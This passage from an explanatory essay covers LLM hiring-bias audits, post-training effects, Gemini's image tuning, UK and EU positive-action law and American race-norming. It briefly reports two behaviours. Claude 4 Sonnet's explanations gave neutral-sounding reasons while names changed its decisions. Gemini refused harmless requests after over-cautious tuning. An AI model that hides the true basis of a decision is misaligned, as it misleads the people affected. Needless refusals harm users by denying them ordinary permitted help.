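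Meta's description contained phrases about valuing people from all backgrounds, which might have explained the result. The researchers deleted these phrases, but the gap stayed about the same size. They did not report results without a warning against bias, so the warning may have contributed to the gap.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the preference. In one setting, the name alone changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 CVs, but none of its explanations mentioned race or sex. A rejected applicant who asked for the reasoning would have received a neutral-sounding account of their qualifications.

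Removing names would not have been enough either, because the models also favoured applicants whose CVs listed an alumni group from Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those who listed Georgetown or Emory. Karvonen and Marks therefore changed the models' internal calculations. At each layer, a language model represents text as a long list of numbers, v. The researchers averaged these numbers over prompts about Black people and over prompts about white people, and used the difference to find a direction, u, that tracks race. They then moved every v to the midpoint, b, between the two groups along that direction:

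v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

This edit makes the position along u the same whichever group the prompt suggests, and a similar edit does this for sex. The edits reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to below 1, but also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

The edit works by making the model ignore race. If a Black applicant's CV understated their ability because past employers had denied them promotions, the model could not allow for that. None of these audits compares the decisions with how well real people later did in the job, so they can show that a model treated applicants differently because of a name, but not that either applicant's CV was a fair record.

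### Why audits disagree

The size and direction of the lean vary. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except for a distinctively Black or white name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap in a large experiment with human recruiters at 108 American companies. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four had no clear gap. Two of the nine results could be due to chance given the number of tests. On sex, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models in that test favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

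Other recent experiments have found disadvantages for women and non-White applicants. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six open-weight models with differently worded job adverts. Assertive, "agentic" language lowered the scores that the models gave female candidates, and language that emphasised cooperation partly reversed this. Coded exclusionary language lowered non-White candidates' scores. The effect was 0.31 for women and between 0.65 and 0.76 for non-White candidates, on a scale where 0 means no consistent difference and 1 means that every comparison went the same way. These figures measure how consistent the penalty was, so they are not comparable with a gap in interview rates.

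A single model can also favour women in hiring but men in pay. According to *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), some models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man with the same CV, and rated women as better qualified, but recommended paying them less. Some models recommended paying a woman around 89 cents for every dollar they recommended for an otherwise identical man. The direction of bias found in an audit can therefore depend on whether it tests hiring or pay.

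The format of the question matters too. The models Gao and colleagues tested judged one applicant at a time, and GPT-3.5-turbo gave both members of a pair the same answer in 94% of cases. A model that must choose between two applicants cannot treat them the same, so even a slight lean will decide some close cases. Rozado (2026), in a report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, made models choose in this way and found that most picked women slightly more often for promotions, university places and loans.

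Comparing two names also doesn't show whether the model raised one applicant's rating or lowered the other's. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added a version of each CV with no name. One model rated a weak CV lower with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name, while another rated a strong CV higher with either. A version of ChatGPT raised its rating only for Black applicants, and only on an underqualified CV.

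For these reasons, a company cannot rely on a published audit to predict how its own system will behave, and would have to test the model with its own adverts, instructions and applicants. The audits also do not settle legal disputes about other products. Gao and colleagues report that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. These claims allege the opposite of what most audits found on race and sex.

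### Does post-training cause the lean?

It is unclear whether the models lean this way because developers overcorrected when training them to avoid racism and sexism. Gao and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, since the lean changed direction between the 2023 model and its successors. But they compared finished models, which also differ in size and in the text they learned from. GPT-3.5-turbo had been through post-training and still favoured white men. Two models from Meta, released four months apart, had gaps of 3.0 points and 0.2 points.

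Better evidence comes from comparing the same model before and after post-training. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) did this for ten pairs of models. Each model made 70,800 choices between two fictional applicants for jobs in 177 occupations, and each CV stated the applicant's sex, race and disability status. The study estimated how much each characteristic affected the choice in log-odds, the same unit as Anthropic's discrimination score.

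They conclude that post-training increased the advantages of women and Black applicants by about 400% and worsened the penalty for disabled applicants by 152%. However, it also made the models, which had previously chosen almost at random, respond much more strongly to qualifications. The last two columns of the table therefore convert the effects into months of work experience by dividing each by the effect of a year's experience at the same stage.

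| Applicant | Effect before | Effect after | In months of experience, before | In months of experience, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.026 | +0.126 | +3.3 | +3.8 |
| Black | +0.019 | +0.096 | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | −4.4 | −2.6 |

Being female counted the same as 3.3 months of experience before post-training and 3.8 months afterwards. Most of the fivefold increase therefore came from the models responding more strongly to everything in the CV. The disability penalty shrank relative to experience. The pattern is the same when measured against the other qualifications in the study, with the advantages of women and Black applicants growing by between a tenth and a half.

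The absolute effect still matters to applicants. Given a man and a woman with equal records, the average model would have chosen the woman 50.6% of the time before post-training and 53.2% afterwards. Post-training caused that change mostly by strengthening a lean towards women the models had already picked up from ordinary text.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, compared ten other pairs and found smaller shifts. They indicated race and sex by name and age by graduation date. On average, post-training moved decisions towards Black applicants by about 1.5 percentage points and towards women by 1.1. Two models accounted for nearly all of the shift on race. One of them, Gemma 3, selected Black applicants 7.1 points less often than white ones before post-training and 0.2 points less often afterwards. If the two groups' CVs were equally reliable, this was a correction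 that stopped near parity. The other, Granite 4, went from 6.5 points against Black applicants to 1.0 in their favour.

The effect on age was again the opposite, with post-training making the models 3.6 points less likely to select older applicants. Eight of the ten pairs moved in that direction. Using intermediate versions of the Olmo 3 models, the researchers traced the change to the stage at which models learn from example answers. The same stage brought the largest improvement in choosing applicants by their qualifications. It is hard to see why training against prejudice would have this effect on older people, unless the examples cover age much less than race and sex.

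Wang and colleagues found an imbalance of that kind for disability. In the safety part of Olmo 3's post-training data, content advocating equality for disabled people was 34% less common than similar content about gender and 40% less common than similar content about race. They did not retrain the model without the imbalance, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

An earlier experiment came closer to showing overcorrection as it happened. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Anthropic models at successive points in training with human feedback, a form of post-training in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its later ones. They asked the models whether to admit a student to a law course, changing only the student's race. Without further instructions, the largest model was 3 percentage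 points less likely to admit a Black student than a white one. The gap narrowed with more training but did not close.

When the prompt told the model not to rely on race, it reached parity after about 600 training steps and favoured Black students after that. When the prompt also asked it to reason about how to avoid bias, it reached parity after about 200 steps and ended up favouring Black students by 7 points. Neither the training nor the instruction had this effect by itself. The researchers had not defined bias or given the model a target rate, so it had no set point at which to stop correcting. They thought favouring Black students might be desirable where a decision was meant to correct historical injustice and local law allowed it.

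This contrasts with the tests of Claude 2.0 later that year, in which similar instructions reduced a preference for Black people instead of creating one. The effect of an instruction against bias evidently varies, so a company that adds one should measure the result.

Post-training can therefore produce or strengthen a lean towards women and Black applicants. No experiment has yet separated the effect of training on prejudice from the effect of training a model to follow instructions and read a CV. Researchers could do so by giving two copies of the same model identical post-training, except that one copy's examples would leave out everything about discrimination.

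### Gemini's pictures of people

Google itself said that mitigation caused Gemini's lean towards disadvantaged groups. In February 2024, the company added a feature to the chatbot that generated images of people. Within weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms and of non-white American founding fathers. Google paused the feature on 22 February.

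The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained the failure in a company blog post. Image generators tend to reproduce stereotypes in their training images, so Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, may well want that range. But the tuning had not allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong, such as those that specified a person's race or a historical setting. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google published no comparison of the model with and without the tuning, but it had little reason to blame its own tuning falsely.

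The same tuning could correct an error in one picture and introduce one in another. If a generator draws nearly every doctor as a man because its training pictures underrepresent women in medicine, adding women makes its output more accurate. Pictures of the founding fathers had no such error, so the tuning made them less accurate. It failed at contextual fairness because Google applied a rule about groups regardless of what each user asked for.

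Even for an ordinary prompt, the right range of people to show is not obvious. Pictures of nurses or engineers can describe the workforce as it is or avoid a stereotype. Ganguli and colleagues had faced the same choice with pronouns. They could instruct a model to use "she" for each occupation about as often as women work in it, or to choose pronouns without regard to those figures, and they wrote that it was unclear which was more appropriate.

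A misleading picture is seldom unlawful discrimination. Discrimination law mostly covers decisions about real people in areas such as work, housing, education and services. The soldiers in Gemini's pictures were fictional, so nobody lost a job or a loan because of them, and Gemini did not treat one real person better than another in a similar situation. Users who wanted an accurate picture received a poor service, but so did everyone else who typed the same words, whatever their race.

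The law could still apply to someone who used the images, such as a landlord or employer who chose them for an advert to signal that people of one race were unwelcome. A language model that screens job applicants is closer to what the law ordinarily covers, because its preference can prevent an applicant from getting an interview.

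## British and EU law: when favouring a group is lawful positive action

A man who loses an interview because a company adjusted its model can sue for sex discrimination in Britain and throughout the EU. The company can admit that it preferred a woman and argue that this was lawful positive action, or it can argue that it only corrected an error and preferred nobody. Courts and tribunals have developed strict rules for the positive action defence, but so far mainly academics have made the error-correction argument.

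### The Equality Act 2010

Under section 13 of Britain's *Equality Act 2010*, a good motive is no defence to direct discrimination. Employers can justify indirect discrimination as proportionate, but they can justify direct discrimination this way only when it is based on age. The Act also lets employers treat disabled people more favourably than others, so the risk of unlawful positive discrimination arises mainly for attributes such as sex, race and sexual orientation.

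Positive action is an exception to these rules. Under section 158, an organisation may take proportionate measures if it reasonably thinks that people who share an attribute suffer a disadvantage connected to it, have different needs or are underrepresented in some activity. Examples in the official code of practice include outreach, bursaries, mentoring and reserved places on training courses. An employer needs some evidence of the problem, but looking at the make-up of its own workforce may be enough.

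Section 158 does not cover preferring one candidate to another in recruitment or promotion. An employer who wants to do that has to use section 159, which came into force in April 2011 and sets three conditions:

- The preferred candidate is as qualified as the other one.
- The employer has no policy of treating people with that attribute more favourably in recruitment or promotion.
- The preference is a proportionate way to overcome the group's disadvantage or increase its participation.

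Lawyers call this the tie-breaker provision. The law firm Lewis Silkin advises in *Positive action in the workplace* that, to show a programme is proportionate, employers should make it targeted and time-limited and take account of their other diversity measures.

The tie-breaker also applies to shortlists. In an example from government guidance, an accountancy firm has several equally good candidates for the last of 20 places on a shortlist, and gives the place to one from an underrepresented ethnic minority. The company with six interview places would therefore have to meet the conditions of section 159. A bank that set a lower threshold for one group of borrowers would come under section 158 instead. It would have to show that the lower threshold was proportionate, but not that the borrowers were equally creditworthy.

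### Furlong v Cheshire Police

In 2017, Mr Furlong, a white heterosexual man, was one of 675 people who applied to become police constables in Cheshire, England. He passed an assessment centre and then an interview. The interviewers made detailed notes on each candidate, but the force graded them only as pass or fail and "deemed" all 127 who passed to be equal.

The force had 85 places in its next intakes. It gave priority first to women, disabled people and candidates from ethnic or sexual minorities, then to people who spoke English as a second language, and then to people who already worked for the force. It filled the remaining places by assessment-centre score and put the other 42 candidates, including Furlong, on hold.

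In *Mr M Furlong v The Chief Constable of Cheshire Police*, decided in February 2019, an employment tribunal in Liverpool had no earlier judgments on section 159 to follow. It accepted that the force reasonably thought women and minorities were underrepresented among its constables, and Furlong did not dispute that diversity was a legitimate aim. But the force had to prove that it met all three conditions of section 159, and it proved none of them.

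The candidates were not equally qualified. Interviewers had given one candidate 27 marks out of 33 and described another, who also passed, as "not ready for the role". The tribunal concluded that the force had set an artificially low threshold so that it could apply positive action to everyone above it. The government had warned against this in its guidance. If the pass mark is 70%, a candidate with 71% and one with 91% are not of equal merit just because both passed. The force had also weakened its case by treating all the candidates who passed as equal and then ranking the remaining ones by score.

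The tribunal also found that the force had a policy of favouring these groups, because it had applied the same order of priority to everyone who passed the interview.

On proportionality, the tribunal thought the force should first have measured the effect of its existing efforts, such as a mentoring scheme and a two-day introductory course for potential recruits. Between 2015 and 2018, the proportion of officers from ethnic minorities had risen from 0.61% to 1.46%, and the proportion of women from 29% to 33%. This reasoning is the least convincing part of the judgment, because ethnic minorities made up 3.09% of Cheshire's population and so were still badly underrepresented, and the 2018 figures may include officers recruited under the disputed scheme.

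The tribunal found that Furlong would have got the job without the preference. He settled with the force and, according to Police Professional's *Positively discriminated against 'white heterosexual man' given job*, was to start as a student officer that September. Other tribunals do not have to follow the judgment, but it shows how strictly a tribunal may apply each condition.

The force did not try to prove that its interviews had underrated anyone. In its 2016 recruitment, 89% of men and 73% of women passed the interview stage. Prejudiced interviewers or a real difference between the candidates could have caused that gap, and the force did not explain it. The tribunal therefore did not have to decide whether an employer may use a protected attribute to correct a biased assessment.

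### No automatic preference in EU law

The European Court of Justice had been deciding similar cases since the 1990s, and Weerts and colleagues review the main ones. In *Kalanke* (1995), a man and a woman with equal qualifications applied to be a section manager for the city of Bremen. The city chose the woman because women were underrepresented at that pay level. The Court ruled against the city because its rule gave women "absolute and unconditional priority". EU law therefore does not allow an automatic preference for one group, even when the candidates are equally qualified.

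Two years later, in *Marschall*, the Court upheld a German rule that also gave priority to equally qualified women. Unlike the earlier rule, this one required the employer to assess every candidate individually and allowed it to choose a man if reasons specific to him outweighed that priority. A rule that favours a group now needs a "saving clause" of this kind.

In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the Court rejected a Swedish university policy that allowed a sufficiently qualified woman to be appointed ahead of a better-qualified man. The Court has been more lenient about training and outreach. In *Badeck*, decided the same year, it accepted minimum percentages of women based on their share of graduates and students in each discipline, but required an objective assessment of every candidate.

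EU law permits positive action but does not require it, so the rules vary between member states, and in some countries they do not cover private companies. British law may be stricter than EU law in one respect, because a standing rule like the one in *Marschall* looks much like the policy that section 159 forbids. Under British government guidance, however, an employer may have a general policy of being prepared to use the tie-breaker when a tie occurs.

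None of these rulings defines how close two candidates must be to count as equal. One of the Court's advisers wrote that absolute equality between candidates was a fiction, and under guidance for the British police there is some flexibility. An employer that uses a model has to express that flexibility as a number.

### Separate thresholds as positive action

In the shortlist example, the company reached parity by setting the threshold at 0.62 for men and 0.54 for women. A woman who scored 0.55 got an interview and a man who scored 0.60 did not. If the company defends this as positive action, it first has to show that the two were equally qualified.

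Weerts and colleagues suggest treating candidates as equal if their scores differ by no more than a set margin, such as 0.05, provided the scores measure merit adequately. The woman and the man in the example would then be tied. The company would need evidence to justify the margin, for instance that past applicants who scored 0.60 did no better in the job than those who scored 0.55. Weerts and colleagues warn that a score can look more precise than it is, which makes it hard for a judge to decide whether two candidates are equal.

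Any such band also produces inconsistent results. A score of 0.55 ties with 0.60, and 0.60 ties with 0.65, but 0.55 does not tie with 0.65. The company could use fixed ranges instead, but then applicants scoring 0.599 and 0.601 might fall into different ranges and count as unequal.

Even with a well-chosen band, separate thresholds would almost certainly fail as positive action because they are automatic. The company rejects every man who scores between 0.54 and 0.62 and invites every woman in that range, whatever else is in their applications. This is the unconditional priority that the Court rejected under EU law in *Kalanke*, and in Britain it is a policy of favouring women, which the rules on positive action do not allow.

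A lawful version would use the model only to identify candidates who are about equal. A recruiter would then read both applications in full and be free to choose the man. The company would also need evidence that women were underrepresented, and would have to check from time to time whether the preference was still necessary. The recruiter would have to exercise judgment in each case, since always choosing the woman would amount to an automatic preference. Similarly, in *Schufa*, a data protection case about credit scores, the Court held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if it plays an important role in a bank's decision.

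Waller, Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that positive action has little to do with automated decisions, because it usually promotes fairness in ways other than changing decisions based on a protected attribute. Section 159 does allow an employer to change a decision because of sex, but only in a way that is hard to automate, so their conclusion is largely right for a system that decides by itself.

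### Models that decide without knowing an applicant's sex

A developer can instead use data on sex only during training, so that the finished model scores a man and a woman with the same record equally. The company then needs to rely on section 159 only if the model still discriminates directly against men.

*Investigating the Legality of Bias Mitigation Methods in the United Kingdom* (Jorgensen, Waller and colleagues, 2024) considers how far mitigation methods rely on protected attributes. Some methods aim to minimise that reliance, which reduces the risk of direct discrimination, but others do not. Jorgensen's doctoral thesis, *Mitigating Negative Impacts from Socio-Technical AI* (2025), sorts methods by whether they make a model more or less reliant on protected attributes, and uses a case study of immigration decisions to discuss how each kind could break British law.

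On this approach, separate thresholds carry a high legal risk and a constraint applied only during training carries a lower one. This can help a company avoid being sued, but it does not identify who received a preference. A method may need to use sex to correct an error about women, and even a model that is not given applicants' sex may favour women without correcting any error, as the one that selected long-haired applicants did.

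Waller and colleagues write that removing protected attributes ensures a system does not discriminate directly. This is too strong, as they partly acknowledge in a footnote. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) points out that direct discrimination in EU law requires no intent, so it can cover some kinds of algorithmic bias even when the model has no access to the attribute. In the British case *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council had offered free swimming to people of state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that this was direct discrimination against a man of 61, even though the council had only wanted to help pensioners.

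Pension age revealed sex exactly for people between 60 and 65, but most features in a job application reveal it much less reliably. Many women have short hair, so a court would be more likely to treat a preference for long hair as indirect discrimination against men. The company could then try to justify the rule without having to prove that the candidates were equally qualified. It would struggle to do so, because hair length has nothing to do with the job. It would have a better argument for a constraint that made the model give less weight to gaps in employment, since many applicants with gaps have been caring for children and may be just as capable.

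The developer's purpose makes the question harder. A rejected man could argue that the company trained the model to select more women, and that he was denied an interview as a result. The company could answer that a woman with the same record would also have been rejected. No British or EU court appears to have decided between these arguments.

A company with good legal advice may therefore choose a constraint that acts only in training, although separate thresholds did better in the admissions experiment by Lipton and colleagues. It may also find that it does not need mitigation. Sargeant and Magnusson (2024) warn in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* that developers who treat every statistical disparity as unlawful discrimination may choose interventions that are ineffective or themselves unlawful.

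### When a correction needs no defence

Many of these difficulties would disappear if bias mitigation did not count as positive action. Weerts and colleagues object that this label assumes a neutral starting point. They find that assumption in three places: the data, the model's predictions and the rule that turns predictions into decisions.

The data are not neutral if they contain measurement bias, for example because recruiters associated ambition and self-confidence with men and so underrated women. Correcting the labels requires some awareness of sex, but Weerts and colleagues argue that it does not violate equal treatment, so the company would not have to meet the conditions for positive action.

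British law gives this argument some support. The UK Supreme Court has held that unconscious bias can amount to direct discrimination. The Equality Act also requires a comparison between people whose circumstances are not materially different. If a woman who scores 0.55 is really as well qualified as a man who scores 0.65, she should be compared with him, and treating them alike does not mean treating any man less favourably.

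Training minimises errors over the whole dataset, so a model may learn to predict well for a large group and badly for a small one. A developer can reduce the problem by giving the small group's records more weight. If predictions improve for that group and get no worse for anyone else, nobody has suffered the disadvantage that a discrimination claim requires. Similarly, a model may diagnose heart disease better in both sexes if it knows a patient's sex, because the disease can present differently in women.

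An organisation must still decide how to use accurate predictions. Austria's employment service used a model to predict whether job seekers would find work, and gave less support to those with the best and the worst prospects. It described the system as neutral. Sweden uses similar predictions to give more support to people with the worst prospects. Weerts and colleagues argue that an agency that chooses between such policies based on how they affect women is taking steps to prevent discrimination. A policy that explicitly preferred women, however, could be positive action.

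They do not think every accurate correction is lawful. They compare adding a fixed amount to every woman's score to a "mechanical thumb". They expect a court to reject this, even if it made the scores more accurate, unless sex is causally connected to the outcome. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the European Court of Justice ruled that insurers could not use sex as a proxy for life expectancy or driving behaviour when setting premiums.

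This is in tension with Weerts and colleagues' argument about measurement bias. If recruiters underrated every woman by the same amount, adding that amount to every woman's score would correct the error exactly. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the form of the correction matters. Weerts and colleagues prefer methods that improve the measurement, such as predicting a different outcome, collecting data in another way or modelling how the error arises. For example, a company could train its model on how well people later performed in the job instead of on recruiters' decisions. Women's scores might rise by just as much, but the company would not have added points because of an applicant's sex.

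The argument does not cover real inequality, such as when women have less relevant experience because employers or schools denied them opportunities. Offsetting that difference promotes equality in a broader sense, and Weerts and colleagues accept that it could sometimes be positive action.

They still consider the boundary partly artificial, because it takes an unequal society as the neutral starting point. They would prefer a legal duty to take active steps against algorithmic discrimination, similar to employers' existing duty to make reasonable accommodations for disabled workers. Under current law, however, an employer that crosses the boundary needs a different and much weaker defence, so it has to know where the boundary lies.

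### Can a developer tell the two apart?

A developer cannot tell from the training data whether a difference between groups is real or the result of prejudice, so they have to look for a second measurement that does not share the data's faults. Weerts and colleagues suggest checking whether past healthcare costs are a reasonable guide to patients' needs by comparing them with an established measure such as the number of chronic conditions. If patients from one ethnic group have more chronic conditions than other patients with the same costs, the costs understate that group's need.

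An employer could have independent assessors re-mark a sample of old applications with names and other signs of sex removed. Suppose the original recruiters rated 60% of men and 40% of women suitable, and the new assessors rate 60% of men and 48% of women suitable. The employer would then have evidence that measurement bias caused 8 points of the 20-point gap. It could reasonably describe removing those 8 points as a correction, but it might need a positive-action defence for removing the other 12.

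The division would be only approximate. The assessors might share the recruiters' prejudices about career breaks, for example, and still underrate women. Past discrimination also becomes harder to classify as time passes. If a prejudiced manager refuses to promote a woman, his assessment of her is wrong, but when she applies for her next job she does have less management experience. The new employer's records of her experience are accurate but may still understate her ability.

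An estimate for the whole group also does not identify which women the recruiters underrated. Lowering the threshold for all women would therefore help some whom the recruiters had judged correctly. The company in this example should instead retrain its model on the new marks, which may show what kinds of application were affected.

A developer can therefore sometimes show that measurement bias exists and estimate its size, but can rarely find the exact point at which correcting it becomes favouring a group. In court, this uncertainty mostly hurts the employer, because once a claimant in Britain has shown facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate. If the employer uses separate thresholds for different groups, the difference in treatment is obvious from the start.

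### Using sensitive data to find and correct bias

All these checks require data on people's protected attributes. European data protection law puts special restrictions on data about race, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not on data about sex or age. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, also distinguishes this "special category data" from the characteristics that equality law protects in its AI guidance, *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?* A company can therefore test its model for bias against women more easily than for bias against an ethnic minority.

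The EU's AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them, use special category data to detect and correct bias. The rule was in Article 10(5). In July 2026, the EU replaced it with a new Article 4a, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The change took effect on 27 July, according to the IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Providers may use the data only if this is strictly necessary, and they have to meet six conditions:

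- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The provider limits re-use of the data and applies strong privacy protections, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it.
- Nobody outside the organisation receives the data or gets access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the permitted storage period ends.
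- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

Article 4a also extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. An employer that buys recruitment software can now rely on this permission to test the software on its own applicants. These organisations must meet the same conditions, but the article does not oblige them to look for bias. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities asked in January 2026 for such processing to remain strictly necessary. The final text includes that requirement.

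The permission is available before most of the duties it supports take effect. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the obligations for high-risk systems in areas such as employment begin in December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules begin in August 2028. A system in the first category that is on the market by December 2027 will generally have to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Some private employers may therefore spend years using older recruitment software whose provider has no duty under the Act to examine the training data for bias.

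Article 4a creates an exception to data protection rules but leaves the EU's equality directives unchanged, so permission to use sensitive data does not by itself allow a company to favour a group. A company could lawfully use data on race to discover that its model underrates Black applicants, and then break discrimination law by giving all of them an automatic preference.

The deletion rule also makes Article 4a a poor basis for separate thresholds by race, because the system would need data on the race of every new applicant for as long as it operated. The rule better suits a developer who uses the data to find biased labels, corrects them and retrains the model.

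The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 allows organisations to use data on race, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity, but this permission does not cover decisions about a particular person. An employer can rely on it to check whether its model rejects too many Black applicants, but not to decide which of them to interview.

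## Race-adjusted scores on an American job test, and the 1991 ban

In the 1980s, the US government's employment service adjusted job seekers' test scores by race before state offices recommended candidates to employers. This nationwide practice was very similar to a bias mitigation method. Congress outlawed it in 1991, and the wording of the ban may also cover some ways of adjusting a classifier.

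### One raw score, several reported scores

The General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) is a set of twelve short tests of reasoning, perception and manual dexterity. It dates from 1947, but state employment offices made little use of it when choosing whom to recommend, partly because researchers had validated it for only a few hundred occupations. By about 1980, the US Employment Service, a branch of the Department of Labor, had concluded from new research that the test could help predict performance in nearly every job.

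But black applicants scored about one standard deviation lower than white applicants on average, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation lower, so an employer who hired from the top of the list risked a disparate-impact claim. The psychologist Gottfredson, a strong opponent of the adjustment, wrote in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994) that the service feared this risk would deter most employers from using the test. The service reasoned that adjusted scores would harm productivity less than the cruder methods employers were already using to balance their workforces.

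In 1981, state offices began reporting each applicant's percentile within their racial group. They used separate conversion tables for black applicants, Hispanic applicants and everyone else, mainly white and Asian people. The service called this within-group scoring, and it later became known as "race-norming". Someone at the 70th percentile had done better than about 70% of a sample of workers from the same group.

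The table shows how the offices reported a raw score of 300. The bookkeeper's figures come from Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991), a hostile article by a newspaper editor. The rest come from the Los Angeles Times' *Adjusted Federal Employment Tests Stir Controversy*.

| Type of job | Black applicant | Latino applicant | White applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant, nurse, engineer, editor | 87 | 74 | 47 |
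| Bookkeeper | 83 | 67 | 45 |
| Machinist, cabinetmaker, toolmaker | 79 | 62 | 39 |
| Helper in agriculture or manufacturing | 59 | 41 | 42 |

Ranking people within their own group is the same as setting a separate threshold for each group. Let F_g(x) be the percentile that a raw score x earns in group g. An office that recommends everyone at or above percentile q will recommend an applicant if:

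F_g(x) ≥ q, or equivalently x ≥ F_g⁻¹(q)

The right-hand side is a raw score that differs by group. In an example from *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of a 1989 National Academies report on the scheme, the 70th percentile for one family of jobs was a raw score of 283 for a black applicant and 327 for a white one. If the applicants in each group resemble the workers in its sample, 30% of each group will pass, which is demographic parity.

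The samples were not good enough to guarantee that. Researchers had drawn them from whichever workers had taken part in earlier studies, and had pooled people in different jobs. The report illustrates the problem with two imaginary jobs. In each, minority workers average 6 points less than majority workers, but the pooled gap is 7 points because a larger share of majority workers are in the higher-scoring job. Adding 7 points to every minority score would overcorrect by one point within each job. The report also applies the real conversion to workers in 72 jobs. With a cutoff that half the non-minority workers would pass, the median pass rate for minority workers was 55%. Applicants may have differed from these workers, so the scheme did not necessarily overshoot parity in practice.

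Applicants did not know that their scores were adjusted by race. A handout falsely told them that a score of 50 meant they had beaten 49% of test-takers nationwide. Employers received an explanation of the method, but not the conversion tables or the applicants' race. Rejected applicants therefore could not have known there were separate thresholds to challenge.

### The Justice Department's objection

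In November 1986, William Bradford Reynolds, the assistant attorney general for civil rights, wrote to the Employment Service that within-group scoring was unlawful. The National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law*, another chapter of the 1989 report, sets out his reasons. He read recent Supreme Court judgments as allowing a racial preference only if nothing else would cure serious and long-standing discrimination by the particular employer, but the service gave black and Hispanic applicants a preference whether or not the employer had ever discriminated. Reynolds also thought the scheme violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination.

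The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, an advocacy group, pointed out that courts had approved several kinds of score adjustment. In 1980, a federal appeals court let New York's prison service add 250 points to each minority candidate's score on a promotion exam. There was evidence that the written part of that exam underpredicted minority candidates' job performance, so the extra points corrected an error. The Employment Service had no such evidence about the GATB. In 1983, however, the same court approved other race-conscious adjustments simply because the existing procedure had an adverse racial impact, which is closer to what the Employment Service was doing.

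The objection shocked some employers, who had believed that the adjusted scores would protect them from discrimination claims. According to the National Academies' *The VG-GATB Program*, 40 states had introduced the new referral system in at least one office by 1989. The Justice and Labor Departments agreed that the service would stop expanding the system while a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, studied the test. The council's 1989 report, *Fairness in Employment Testing*, left the legal question open but recommended that the adjustments continue.

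### The council's argument

The council first considered how weakly the test predicted job performance. It measured validity by the correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect prediction. The average correlation, corrected for unreliable ratings, was 0.30, and about 90% of the jobs fell between 0.20 and 0.40. At 0.30, the chance of being an above-average worker is 62% for someone who scores higher than 84% of test-takers and 38% for someone who scores higher than only 16%.

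Many people who would do the job well therefore fail a test with a single cutoff. This can happen to low scorers of any race, but if one group has a lower average score, a larger proportion of its able members fall below the cutoff. The council illustrated this with 136 working carpenters, whom it classed as good or poor workers by their supervisors' ratings.

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
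|---|---|---|
| Good workers who passed the test | 60 of 71 (85%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Poor workers who passed the test | 9 of 20 (45%) | 5 of 29 (17%) |
| Those who passed who were good workers | 60 of 69 (87%) | 8 of 13 (62%) |

The first row gives the true positive rates, which the equal opportunity metric compares. The rate is 35 percentage points lower for black carpenters than for white carpenters. But the third row shows that a black carpenter who passed was less likely to be a good worker than a white carpenter who passed. By that standard, the test favored black carpenters. Amsterdam's welfare model produced the same kind of disagreement, with each group worse off on at least one measure.

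The council gave more weight to the first row. It accepted that the test was not inherently biased against minorities and, if anything, slightly overpredicted how well black workers would perform. It justified adjusting the scores on moral grounds, arguing that the test's inadequacies should not fall most heavily on groups already burdened by discrimination.

The size of adjustment that this argument supports follows from the test's validity. Suppose that black applicants average m standard deviations below white applicants on the test, and that the test, with validity r, predicts equally well for both groups. Black workers will then average rm below white workers in job performance. Now take a black worker and a white worker who perform equally well. The black worker is further above the average for their group, by rm. Each extra standard deviation of performance raises a worker's expected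 test score by r, so this makes up r × rm of the gap in scores. The remaining gap is:

m − r²m = (1 − r²)m

This is how much the council's "performance-based" adjustment would add to each black applicant's score. With m = 1 and r = 0.30, it comes to 0.91 standard deviations. Within-group scoring adds 1.00, so by the standard of equal opportunity it overcorrects by only 0.09. If the test predicted performance perfectly, the performance-based adjustment would be zero, and the entire within-group adjustment would be a preference.

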